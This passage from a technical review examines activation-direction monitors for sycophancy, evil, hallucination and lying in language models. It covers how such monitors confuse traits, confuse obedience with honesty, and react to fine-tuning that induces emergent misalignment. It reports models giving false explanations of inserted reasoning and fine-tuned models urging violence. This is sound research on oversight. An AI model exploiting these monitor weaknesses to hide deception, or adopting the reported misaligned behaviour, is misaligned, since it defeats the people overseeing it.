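The left side is the direct comparison. The expression in square brackets is the controlled comparison, in which the confidence intervals of the two versions overlapped on every trait, including sycophancy. The last term compares two datasets that both state the truth, so it reflects only how the answers were written. If the sycophancy direction responds to compliant wording, that response appears in the last term, so it affects the direct comparison but not the controlled one.

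This doesn't prove that wording explains the gap. A difference can be real even when the intervals overlap, and using the same templates on both sides makes small gaps easier to detect. Reporting the last term separately would help, because false facts could not cause a sycophancy gap between the two true controls.

A simple classifier based on word counts told instructed answers from immersive ones with 89.3% accuracy, but with only 59.6% accuracy on a fact left out of its training. Most of the difference in wording is therefore specific to each fact, and a small part is shared across facts. A score that separates the two groups by half a standard deviation would give roughly 59.6% accuracy. The sycophancy gaps are about that size or smaller, so the small shared difference in wording could be enough to produce them.

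The gaps are also too small to be useful on single answers. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57, and a gap of 0.56 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. Averaging over many answers can reveal such a gap, but a live monitor scores one answer at a time.

### What the perfect test score did not cover

Jayabahu gives a formula that helps explain why the eight directions' perfect held-out AUROC can mean so little. Suppose half of the examples come from a model told to be honest and half from a model told to deceive. A detector that responds only to the instruction, and not to lying, agrees with the correct label at a rate of

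$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

where *d* is how often the model actually lies under each instruction. If it lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 98% of the time when told to deceive, the instruction detector is right 98% of the time.

The standard persona pipeline makes this worse because its judge discards responses in which the model failed to follow its instruction, so the instruction and the trait agree in every remaining response. This filter usefully removes mislabelled examples, but it also removes the only examples that could distinguish the trait from obedience to the prompt.

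### Lie detectors and role-play

There is stronger evidence of confusion with obedience for lie and deception probes, a related type of detector tested by von Klinski and colleagues. Most of these probes were trained classifiers, and none were persona directions for sycophancy or evil. But some were built from opposing instructions much like those in the persona pipeline, so their failures are relevant.

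The table gives AUROCs for seven existing detectors and one new one in Llama 3.3 70B. The second column covers the role-play answers with the original prompts, and the third covers true and false role-play answers after the same character prompt. The last column covers the square-brackets test of obedience.

| Training examples | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
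|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
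| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe, including forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two probes built from instructions about honesty are the closest to persona directions. They use nearly the same training examples, but one comes from principal component analysis (PCA) and the other from logistic regression. With the same character prompt before every answer, the PCA probe still works fairly well, while the logistic regression probe does worse than chance. A persona direction is a difference in means, so it is unclear which probe it would resemble.

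The most troubling result is in the last column, where an AUROC of 0.032 means that in about 97% of pairs, the probe scores a correct answer in the wrong brackets as less honest than a false answer in the right ones. A monitor with this flaw would tend to flag harmless disobedience as lying and miss lies that the model was asked to tell. Only the "Are you being deceptive?" probe avoids this, but it fails the easiest test, in the second column.

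Obedience could link several of the persona traits in these tests, though it is not one of them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that it lowers a lie detector's score and raises the score along a sycophancy direction. If they are right, a change in how closely a model follows its prompt could shift both scores with no change in lying or flattery.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the default assistant believes, because the user receives the same false statement whether or not the character believes it. A flat-earther character therefore lies when it says that the Earth is flat, and a probe that accepts the claim fails their test. This definition makes sense for safety, but the character arguably isn't lying, so a probe designed to detect an intention to deceive could fail the test without being defective. This objection doesn't apply to the formatting test, which involves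 no character.

Their new probe shows that better training data can fix much of the problem. They added questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer, so the model can't both obey and answer truthfully. The probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to stop it from confusing obedience with truth. Its score of 0.976 with shared character prompts is more impressive, and it scored at least 0.900 on both role-play tests across all three models they tested.

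A detector can pass the tests for known confounders and still not be specific. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of these tests, including the one for obedience, but only 0.171 with shared character prompts. Some other, unidentified property must be causing its errors.

### Keeping three traits out of nine

Researchers sometimes drop directions that overlap. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built directions for nine candidate traits in Qwen3-8B. They kept the sycophantic, evil and dishonest directions, which were approximately linearly independent, and did not keep one for hallucination.

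Discarding traits whose directions overlap strongly is a reasonable way to avoid reporting the same signal several times. But it also removes the traits that are most informative about cross-trait false alarms, because strongly overlapping directions are the most likely to set off each other's monitors. The three remaining traits therefore don't show that persona directions are usually independent.

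Even the three remaining directions all responded to the same text. Hao and colleagues inserted a sentence into a model's private reasoning, for example that it must leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because it hates humans. The model usually followed the instruction. When asked why Einstein was missing, Qwen3-8B gave the inserted reason only 1% of the time and otherwise gave an unrelated explanation. Hao and colleagues measured how closely the activations during these explanations aligned with each direction. The strongest alignment across the 50 subjects was 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty.

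These explanations can fairly be called dishonest. Calling them evil is more doubtful, and the inserted hatred of humans doesn't seem to explain the figure for evil, which was still 0.43 when the inserted reason was mild, such as Einstein's name having been misused in propaganda. The evil direction may therefore be responding to something other than malice. But these figures are maximums over 50 subjects, and the analysis covers only explanations that followed an inserted reason. Without honest explanations for comparison, it is unclear whether 0.43 is unusual.

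### The missing matrix

As of October 2026, no published cross-trait matrix appears to give false alarm rates for evil, sycophancy and hallucination monitors on live responses. Several studies have built most of what is needed to produce one.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained detectors for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and published the code and data. They tested each detector only on its own behaviour. Running each one on the other two test sets would have given six cross-trait results.

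Even the sycophancy detector's score on its own trait is hard to interpret. Its best AUROC on a new subject, arithmetic, was 0.879. In the training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic examples were genuine agreement with a user who was right. A detector that responded to any agreement would score those the same as the sycophantic examples and score the rest lower, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, 0.879 is barely better than that. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test sycophantic against genuine agreement, and that their scores may partly measure repetition of the user's words.

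*AgentDecept* (2026) reports detection at a fixed false alarm rate for three kinds of deception by AI agents: falsification, concealment and equivocation. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A threshold based on neutral turns doesn't show how often the probe flags concealment that involves no falsification.

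Other studies include grids or pairs of traits but don't test for cross-trait false alarms. The grid in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) covers different datasets for the same behaviour, either deception or sycophancy. *PERSONA* steered a model with its "nervous" vector and measured carelessness, whose vector had a correlation of 0.601 with the nervous one. Nervousness changed more than carelessness did. This is reassuring for steering, but a carelessness monitor might still flag a nervous reply.

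For the three traits themselves, the available evidence is mostly indirect:

- **Evil and hallucination.** *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) broke persona directions down into features shared by two models. A feature for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten closest to both the evil and the hallucination direction. Its cosine with each was below 0.4, so it can add at most about 0.16 to the cosine between them, but a very theatrical response might still raise both scores.
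- **Hallucination and sycophancy.** In *Neural Transparency*, the intensity of the trait in a system prompt explained only 34% of the variance in the hallucination score, compared with 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 73–90% for traits such as empathy and toxicity. Much of the variation in the hallucination score therefore came from something else, which may or may not have been other traits.
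- **Sycophancy and evil.** Hao and colleagues found these directions roughly independent in one model. Independent directions can still give correlated scores, as the alignment of both with the same invented explanations may illustrate.

Filling the matrix would not take a large experiment. Zeng and colleagues already include all three traits among their 53. Three traits have eight combinations, counting responses that show none of them. Supporting a 1% false alarm limit takes 299 independent responses per combination, or 2,392 in total. Jayabahu's advice to score one frozen direction across conditions applies here too, because an operator's monitor would not be refitted for each group. Labelling every response for all three traits would take the most work.

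## What happens when the shared component is removed

When trait directions overlap, subtracting the overlap can almost eliminate false alarms on a chosen trait, but it also removes any of the monitored trait's own signal that lay in the overlap.

### Subtracting one trait from another

To make trait A's monitor ignore trait B, take *d_A*, subtract its projection onto *d_B*, and rescale what is left to length one:

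$$r = d_A - (d_A\cdot d_B)\,d_B, \qquad \lVert r\rVert = \sin\theta, \qquad d_{A\setminus B} = \frac{r}{\sin\theta}$$

Subtracting the part of trait A's direction that lies along trait B's direction, *d_B*, leaves the residual direction. It is perpendicular to *d_B*, so when trait A is scored along it, a shift along *d_B* no longer changes the score. The method assumes that trait B moves activations along *d_B* in live use, as it did on average in the extraction set.

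Deleting the component from the activation instead of the direction gives the same score:

$$\big(a - (a\cdot d_B)\,d_B\big)\cdot d_A \;=\; s_A - s_B\cos\theta \;=\; a\cdot r$$

The middle expression also shows that an operator who has stored both scores can make the correction without the activations.

The equivalence holds for a dot product at a single layer. It can fail for a nonlinear classifier or for cosine similarity, which also divides by the activation's length. Deleting the component while the model is running, as Pandey did with the sycophancy direction, also breaks the equivalence because it changes what every later layer computes.

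Rescaling matters too. Without it, the scores shrink by a factor of sin θ and the old threshold is too high.

The table uses the same invented monitor as before, with noise of standard deviation 1, a trait shift of 4 and a threshold of 2. After the subtraction, A-only responses score 4 sin θ on average.

| Cosine | Alarms on B-only, before | Alarms on B-only, after | Alarms on A-only, before | Alarms on A-only, after |
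|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 2.3% | 98% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.3% | 98% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 2.3% | 98% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 2.3% | 98% | 40% |

At a cosine of 0.5, removing the shared component is worthwhile for most purposes, since it lowers detection by five percentage points and false alarms by 48. At 0.9, the resulting monitor misses most cases of its own trait, but raising the original monitor's threshold instead would be worse. Reducing false alarms on B-only responses to 2.3% at that cosine would require a threshold of 5.6, at which the original monitor would catch only 5.5% of A-only responses.

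An operator can also subtract only part of the projection. At a cosine of 0.5, subtracting half of it lowers false alarms on B from 50% to 19% and reduces detection by less than one point. At a cosine of 0.9, subtracting half lowers false alarms only from 95% to 81%.

The subtraction also affects detection of responses that show both traits. At a cosine of 0.5, trait B adds to trait A's score, so the original monitor catches nearly all of these responses, while the corrected one catches 93%. At a cosine of −0.5, trait B lowers trait A's score, and the subtraction raises detection from 50% to 93%.

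### Removing what a whole set shares

With many traits, researchers may prefer to remove one common component from all of them. The simplest candidate is the average direction:

$$r_k = d_k - \bar d, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} d_j$$

Subtracting the average direction assumes that every direction contains the same unwanted component, in the same amount and with the same sign. It works badly for small sets, because the average also contains a share of each trait. With two traits, the residuals are exact opposites, so the two monitors give the same score with opposite signs, and trait B counts as evidence against trait A. *PERSONA* shows a similar effect in steering, where adding the "outgoing" vector and subtracting the "compassionate" one kept the model's extraversion high but lowered its agreeableness. With *K* otherwise unrelated traits, the cosine between any two residuals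 is −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.5 for three traits and −0.14 for eight.

A second candidate is the first principal component *p*, the line along which the directions vary most:

$$r_k = d_k - (d_k\cdot p)\,p$$

Removing *p* can handle directions with opposite signs, but it assumes that the largest common pattern is unwanted. Traits that lie close to *p* lose the most. The result also depends on whether the software subtracts the average before computing *p*. Take two traits at a cosine of 0.5. Without the subtraction, *p* lies midway between them, and removing it leaves opposite directions again. With the subtraction, *p* is the difference between them, and removing it leaves two identical monitors.

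Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation takes the traits one at a time and subtracts from each whatever it shares with the ones before it:

$$r_k = d_k - \sum_{j<k}(d_k\cdot e_j)\,e_j, \qquad e_k = \frac{r_k}{\lVert r_k\rVert}$$

The result depends on the order of the traits. The first trait keeps its whole direction, and the last loses everything it shares with any other.

Symmetric whitening, which chemists know as Löwdin orthogonalisation, avoids having to choose an order. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on training a policy under several constraints, gives the formula:

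$$E = D\,G^{-1/2}, \qquad G = D^{\top}D$$

The columns of *D* are the trait directions, and *G* holds their pairwise cosines. The directions must be linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025), a paper on quantum theory, describes the new vectors as the least distorted orthogonal set. If two directions are 60° apart, the method turns each outwards by 15°.

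Making the directions orthogonal to each other does not stop cross-trait false alarms, however. Trait B still moves activations along its original direction *d_B*, whatever direction its monitor now uses. Trait A's monitor therefore has to be orthogonal to *d_B*, and both Gram-Schmidt (for the first trait) and symmetric whitening fail to ensure this. The following matrix does it for every trait at once:

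$$R = D\,G^{-1}, \qquad D^{\top}R = I$$

Each column of *R*, rescaled to length one, is a trait's residual direction after projecting out all the other traits' directions. These residual directions are generally not orthogonal. For example, if there are only two traits and their original directions have a cosine of 0.5, their residual directions have a cosine of −0.5.

The table compares the procedures for trait A's monitor in the two-trait example, at a cosine of 0.5.

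| Procedure | Alarms on A-only | Alarms on B-only | Alarms on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Subtract the average | 50% | under 0.01% | 2.3% |
| Gram-Schmidt, A first | 98% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Gram-Schmidt, A second | 93% | 2.3% | 93% |
| Symmetric whitening | 97% | 17% | 99.8% |
| Residual directions (*R*) | 93% | 2.3% | 93% |

Subtracting the average gives the lowest false alarm rate but makes the monitor nearly useless when both traits are present. Testing only on responses that each show only trait A or only trait B would not reveal this problem.

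### Whitening activations and training on other traits

None of these procedures deals with background variation. In the earlier example with formality, the two trait directions were already orthogonal, but formal responses still raised both scores. Whitening by the covariance of the activations does address this. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which is the same as scoring them with new weights:

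$$w_A = \Sigma^{-1}v_A, \qquad s = w_A\cdot(a-\mu)$$

In the formality example, the new weights subtract part of the formality direction from *d_A*. If the operator sets the threshold for a 2.3% false alarm rate on neutral text, the monitor detects 94% of responses that show only trait A, up from 59%. But the subtracted part also overlaps with trait B, so B now lowers trait A's score, and the monitor detects only 69% of responses that show both traits.

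Covariance whitening assumes that activations vary in the same way whether or not a trait is present. It also needs more data than the 200 responses that the standard extraction recipe yields. With 3,584 dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse unless the sample contains at least 3,585 independent responses. Ordinary unlabelled text can supply the rest, and adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ makes the inverse more stable.

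How much whitening helps depends on how often trait B appears in the text used to estimate the covariance. At a cosine of 0.5, and leaving formality aside, whitening lowers false alarms on trait B from 50% to 6% if half of the sample shows trait B. If only 1% of it does, they fall only to 41%, because B then contributes little to the covariance.

Some evidence suggests that the covariance matters in real models. *The Geometry of Lies* built persona directions from ten families of role-play questions and tried to predict how well each direction would detect different kinds of lies. A cosine weighted by the covariance explained 67% of the variation in detection performance, compared with 41% for a plain cosine. However, the paper notes that the weighted cosine can come close to measuring the detector's own performance, which weakens this evidence.

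The remaining option is to train a classifier with other traits among the negatives. Logistic regression, for example, chooses the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where *yᵢ* is 1 if response *i* shows trait A and −1 if it doesn't, and λ discourages large weights. The classifier learns from the data how much of the overlap to discard, and it does not need to assume that trait B acts along a single known direction.

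If every positive example shows only trait A and every negative example shows only trait B, the classifier will tend to learn the difference between the two directions, which has the same flaw as subtracting the average. The training set should therefore also include neutral responses and responses that show both traits. Even then, training doesn't teach the classifier to ignore traits that are missing from the training set.

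This method has perhaps the best experimental support of those covered here, although the evidence comes from related detectors. When von Klinski and colleagues trained a lie probe on forced wrong answers, it stopped confusing lying with disobedience. Klein removed most of the systematic leakage between opinions of food and service by making the two vary independently in the training data.

### Errors grow as the residual shrinks

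All of these examples assume that the directions are known exactly, but in practice each one is estimated by averaging over a limited number of responses. Subtracting the shared component shortens the true signal but not the random errors, so the errors make up a larger part of what remains.

Suppose each estimated direction has a cosine of *q* with the true one, and that the two errors are unrelated to each other and to both traits. The cosine between the estimated residual direction and the true one is then

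$$\frac{q\,\sin\theta}{\sqrt{1-q^4\cos^2\theta}}$$

With *q* = 0.9, the cosine between the estimated and true residuals is 0.85 when the true directions have a cosine of 0.5, and 0.57 when they have a cosine of 0.9. In the second case, about two-thirds of the estimated residual's squared length lies outside the true residual's direction.

The errors also cause the researcher to subtract too little, because the measured cosine is *q*² cos θ. A true cosine of 0.9 is measured as 0.73. False alarms on B-only responses then fall to 14% instead of 2.3%, and detection of A-only responses is about 42%. At a true cosine of 0.5, the false alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 87%.

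A *q* of 0.9 is not especially pessimistic. Geng and colleagues computed directions from different character pairs, and the median correlation between those directions was 0.595. If the directions differ randomly from pair to pair, an average of five would have a cosine of about 0.94 with the average over a very large number of pairs. However, errors that two traits share, for example because both used the same questions, partly cancel in the subtraction.

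### Whitening a set of scores or deleting one

People often treat whitening and removal as the same thing, but they differ in whether a later classifier can recover the original information. Let *s* be a list of *K* trait scores with average *s̄* and covariance *C*. Whitening replaces it with

$$z = C^{-1/2}(s-\bar s), \qquad s = C^{1/2}z+\bar s$$

The second equation recovers the original scores, so whitening loses no information, and any rule that uses *s* has an exact equivalent that uses *z*. Herrmann and colleagues whitened their persona scores with a transformation of this kind, and Nghiem and colleagues whitened the drift of their seven trait scores using the cosines between the directions.

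Whitening can still change results in practice. An alarm based on one whitened score behaves differently from one based on a single original score. Whitening also magnifies dimensions with little variance, which may be mostly noise, so it may improve or worsen the performance of a classifier that penalises large weights.

Deleting the shared component removes information that can't be recovered from the remaining activations. In the two-trait example, suppose someone deletes the component midway between *d_A* and *d_B* from every activation. A response that shows both traits equally differs from neutral text only along that component, so the deletion makes their activations identical. No classifier trained on the remaining activations could distinguish the two.

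The *K* residual scores from *R* together contain the same information as the *K* original scores, because either set can be calculated from the other. The operator loses information by keeping only trait A's residual score. Some whitening software also deletes information, because it drops the dimensions with the least variance to keep the calculation stable.

### When the shared part is an artefact

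In the trade-off above, removing the shared component reduced detection because part of trait A's real signal lay along trait B's direction. But removing the shared component can improve detection if it comes only from the extraction prompts.

Suppose, as in the earlier contamination example, that each direction is the sum of a true trait component and an equally long component *c*, which reflects the model's reaction to being told to play a part. The measured cosine between directions is again 0.5. When a live response shows trait A spontaneously, the activation moves only along the true component. The original monitor catches 80% of these responses, because half of its direction's squared length comes from *c*. Removing *c* raises the catch rate to 98%.

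Subtracting *d_B* would be a cruder repair here because *d_B* contains trait B's own component as well as *c*. It would raise detection to 90% and make trait B lower trait A's score. A better estimate of *c* might come from harmless role-play, by comparing a model's responses with and without an instruction to talk like a pirate.

Spontaneous examples of the traits can show whether to remove the shared component. If unprompted sycophancy moves activations along that component, removing it will reduce detection. Geometry alone can't show this, because the cosine is 0.5 whether the component is an artefact or a real feature of the traits.

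Geng and colleagues found some evidence that much of the shared structure is real, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They repeated their comparison with human character ratings after removing a component from all 385 trait directions.

| Directions | Correlation with human trait structure |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.765 |
| Average direction subtracted | 0.764 |
| First principal component removed | 0.614 |

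Subtracting the average made almost no difference because the average was only 6.8% as long as a typical direction. The average and the first component point in quite different directions (their cosine is 0.296), so a researcher who reports removing "the shared component" needs to specify which one.

The fall to 0.614 suggests that the first component, which roughly corresponds to competence, carries real information about how traits relate. However, some fall was to be expected because Geng and colleagues removed competence from the model's directions but not from the human ratings. The result concerns the similarity between traits and does not give any monitor's detection or false alarm rate.

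### Orthogonal directions in steering

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* tried making its directions for the Big Five traits strictly orthogonal, and steering became substantially weaker, though the paper gives no figures for the drop. It then orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. It argues that some traits share meaning that the model needs to write coherently, and that removing this shared meaning pushes the directions away from the activations the model normally produces.

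The paper gives all ten pairwise cosines, which range from −0.554 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.682 for extraversion and openness. From these, one can calculate that openness would keep about 65% of its length if the other four directions were subtracted, and that conscientiousness, the least affected, would keep about 83%. In the hypothetical monitor, these losses would lower detection from 98% to 73% for openness and 91% for conscientiousness.

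Lost length does not seem to explain everything, though. The paper singles out agreeableness and openness, whose cosine was only 0.373, and reports that results dropped significantly when the researchers orthogonalised this pair. Removing that overlap from one direction would turn it by 22°. Without figures for the drop, it is hard to know whether it was modest or the shared part was unusually important for steering.

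For a monitor, the cutoff of 0.5 would need to apply to the absolute value of the overlap. Extraversion and openness are the only pair above 0.5, but agreeableness and neuroticism have a negative overlap that is also larger than 0.5 in size, so each trait would tend to hide the other.

A direction that steers poorly may still detect the trait well. A steering vector has to cause the behaviour, and the shared component may produce much of that effect. A monitor only has to separate responses with the trait from responses without it, and a component that raises every score equally does not help with that. *PERSONA* instead leaves its correlated vectors as they are, on the grounds that their side effects are predictable. If side effects on monitoring scores are also predictable, the operator could subtract the expected amount, as *s_A* − *s_B* cos θ does.

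### Detection before and after removal

The most direct test would count how often a monitor for one trait gives false alarms on another trait, before and after removing the shared component. A few published experiments measure part of this.

In four models, Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the subspace (a small set of directions) for one kind of sycophantic behaviour from the activations, then checked how well a linear classifier could still detect the others. In early layers, removing sycophantic agreement made genuine agreement slightly harder to detect, and vice versa. In deeper layers, removing either one did not affect detection of the other. Praise remained as detectable as before at every depth.

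This suggests that subtraction does little to weaken detection of the target trait in layers where the behaviours are already well separated, as the arithmetic predicts for small cosines. Subtraction is also least needed in those layers. The experiment measured whether the target trait was still detectable, but not whether its monitor still gave false alarms for the removed trait.

A model may also represent a trait outside the directions that researchers remove. Jain and colleagues added the main directions for each of three motives for sycophancy to the activations for a neutral character. With eight directions per motive, this reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for one motive and 86% for another. But removing the same directions while the model was playing a sycophantic character changed its behaviour by less than 7%. They conclude that the model represents these motives redundantly.

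If trait B is redundant in this way, responses that show it could still raise the score of trait A's monitor after the monitor is made orthogonal to *d_B*, through another direction that the extraction set did not reveal. This is one reason to measure false alarms on new B-only responses instead of inferring them from the new cosine.

*The Geometry of Lies* gives the clearest before-and-after result for detection, although it removes wording instead of a second trait. The test uses the dataset in which nearly every lie is a false denial of knowledge. The researchers built a "knowledge direction" from activations over the same scripted denial, which followed a question the model could answer in half of the examples and a question nobody could answer in the other half. They also built a wording direction from scripted denials minus scripted claims to know, and subtracted it.

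| Test set, Llama 3.3 70B | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.865 | 0.349 |
| Only answers that read "I do not know the answer." | 0.793 | 0.792 |

The direction apparently succeeded on the full dataset because it responded to denials. Once that part was removed, it tended to rank honest answers above lies. Much of the drop in AUROC makes sense if the rest of the direction tracks whether the model knows the answer, because an honest claim to know would then score about as high as a lie. That alone would give an AUROC near 0.5, so something else must have lowered it further.

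The subtraction barely hurt detection when every answer had the same wording, and the direction's AUROC stayed above the 0.733 that random directions reached. Someone who tested only on the full dataset would have concluded that the subtraction had ruined the detector. The same could happen with persona monitors. If most sycophantic responses in a test set also contain invented facts, removing the hallucination direction will appear to damage the sycophancy monitor, even if the monitor loses only its ability to detect sycophancy through the invented facts.

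## What the shared component reveals about general misalignment

The shared component that subtraction removes may itself be worth monitoring. If it rises with many kinds of bad behaviour, it could serve as a general signal of misalignment, though it wouldn't show which behaviour had gone wrong. Fine-tuning is a good place to look for such a signal because training on one narrow task can change many behaviours at once.

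### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave users lethal advice, recommended violence to people who needed money fast, and called for the end of humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning, appears in prompts and content outside the training domain, and isn't just a loss of capability. A model trained on bad medical advice does not meet this definition just by giving more bad medical advice.

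The effect varies a lot in strength. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, report that roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned in the original experiment. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same code, 3.4% of its responses were misaligned after training with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and 0.3% were misaligned after training all the weights.

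Later in 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets shift in similar directions. Their direction compares two models instead of two sets of responses:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}$$

Deleting this direction suppressed the misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues found a related "misaligned persona" feature that GPT-4o already had and that fine-tuning made more active.

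If all kinds of bad training data push a model the same way, then its activations will shift along every trait direction that overlaps with that push. A sycophancy alarm could then indicate general misalignment even if the model has not become sycophantic. However, the difference between two models includes everything that the training changed, harmless or not.

### Seven traits and seven datasets

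The most detailed test comes from Nghiem and colleagues, whose monitor follows a model's scores during fine-tuning. Their seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. They built the directions from each original model and kept them fixed while they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on these datasets:

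| Dataset | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Code with deliberate security flaws | Calibration |
| Jailbroken | Mostly harmless requests, plus a few harmful ones that the assistant fulfils | Calibration |
| Bad medical advice | Plausible but harmful recommendations | Calibration |
| GSM8K | Mathematics problems, as a harmless control | Calibration |
| Evil numbers | Number sequences with negative associations | Held out |
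| Risky financial advice | High-risk recommendations | Held out |
| Subtle misinformation | Plausible but risky medical, legal and security advice | Held out |

Each run fine-tuned a model with LoRA on 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints. Using three random seeds per model and dataset gave 48 calibration runs and 36 held-out runs.

The researchers asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They set aside refusals, code and incoherent answers, and counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30. They labeled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned, a threshold they chose using the calibration data.

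If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint counts as dangerous when at least five are misaligned. A model with a true rate of 6% would often have a measured rate anywhere from 3% to 9%, so some of the monitor's apparent errors near the threshold may be errors in the labels.

### One axis of drift

Nghiem and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the seven score changes measured at the end of each of the 48 calibration runs. The first component explained 78.6% of the variance. Drift along this component mostly lowers harmlessness and helpfulness scores, and to a lesser extent honesty and corrigibility. It also raises power-seeking, confidence and, more weakly, sycophancy. A sycophancy monitor's reading would therefore tend to rise as a model drifted along this component, whether or not the model's behavior had become more sycophantic.

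The overlap between the trait directions could produce much of this pattern. On average, the directions for the four desirable traits have positive cosines with each other and cosines between −0.20 and −0.45 with the other three. Whitening the scores with these cosines removes the effect of the overlap.

The table gives the first component's share of the variance. The random figure, computed without whitening, is the 95th percentile of that share for drift of the same size in random directions. The last column is computed from the full activations instead of the seven traits.

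| Model | Before whitening | After whitening | Random drift | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 84.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 50.2% |
| Mistral | 94.4% | 90.3% | 66.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen | 91.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma | 99.6% | 98.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| All four pooled | 78.6% | 56.9% | 54.5% | – |

The axis stays dominant after whitening, at 67.2% to 98.3% within single models. But the headline 78.6% pools all four models, and the comparable whitened figure is 56.9%. Random drift also produces surprisingly high scores, probably because the directions overlap and the runs with the largest drift dominate the variance. The paper gives no random-drift figure for whitened scores, so it is hard to judge how impressive Llama's 67.2% is.

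The figure from the random comparison may also be too low. The comparison gives each of a model's 12 runs its own direction, but three runs on the same dataset probably move a model in nearly the same way. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, drifts from different seeds had cosines of at least 0.973. Each model may therefore have only about four independent drifts. Four unrelated drifts of equal length would give a first component of 25%, or 33% if the software subtracts the average first. Mistral's 36.9% in the full activations is barely above 33%. If one dataset moved a model three times as far as each of the others, the first component would be 75% even without any shared direction, assuming the software doesn't subtract the average.

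Leaving out one dataset at a time gives better evidence for a shared axis. The recomputed axis always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 with the original, so the axis doesn't depend on any single dataset. Adding the three held-out datasets barely changed it (cosine similarity 0.992). The shared axis appears to be real within the space of these seven traits.

### Harmless training moves the same way

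In Llama and Gemma, however, drift from the mathematics problems points in the same direction as drift from the harmful medical advice. Nearly every dataset's drift in these two models has a cosine of about 0.98 with the main axis. Only the distance differs. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless runs also differ somewhat in direction. (Mistral's mathematics runs were not entirely harmless, as nine of their checkpoints crossed the 6% threshold.)

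Distance along the main axis is not enough to separate runs with few misaligned answers from runs with many. Two Llama runs drifted equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. At a cosine of 0.98, about 4% of a drift's squared length lies off the main axis, so any difference between these two runs in the seven scores must be in that 4%.

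Longer training causes a similar problem. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. All of them stayed below the 6% threshold, but a monitor that used only the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. When the monitor also used the number of training steps, the false-alarm rate fell to zero in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. The monitor still flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice.

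Much of the main axis may therefore reflect how far training has moved a model from its original state. Drake and Eberstadt found a comparable pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. They built one axis from the difference between the instruction-tuned model and its base model (the version before instruction tuning), and another from the difference between misaligned and aligned responses. They then trained the instruction-tuned model on insecure or secure code, using LoRA or full fine-tuning.

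All four fine-tuned models moved back towards the base model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80 on the first axis. Only LoRA training on insecure code moved the model clearly towards the misaligned responses, with a cosine of 0.11, and only that model showed substantial misalignment. The fully fine-tuned models moved just as far from the instruction-tuned model but still behaved well.

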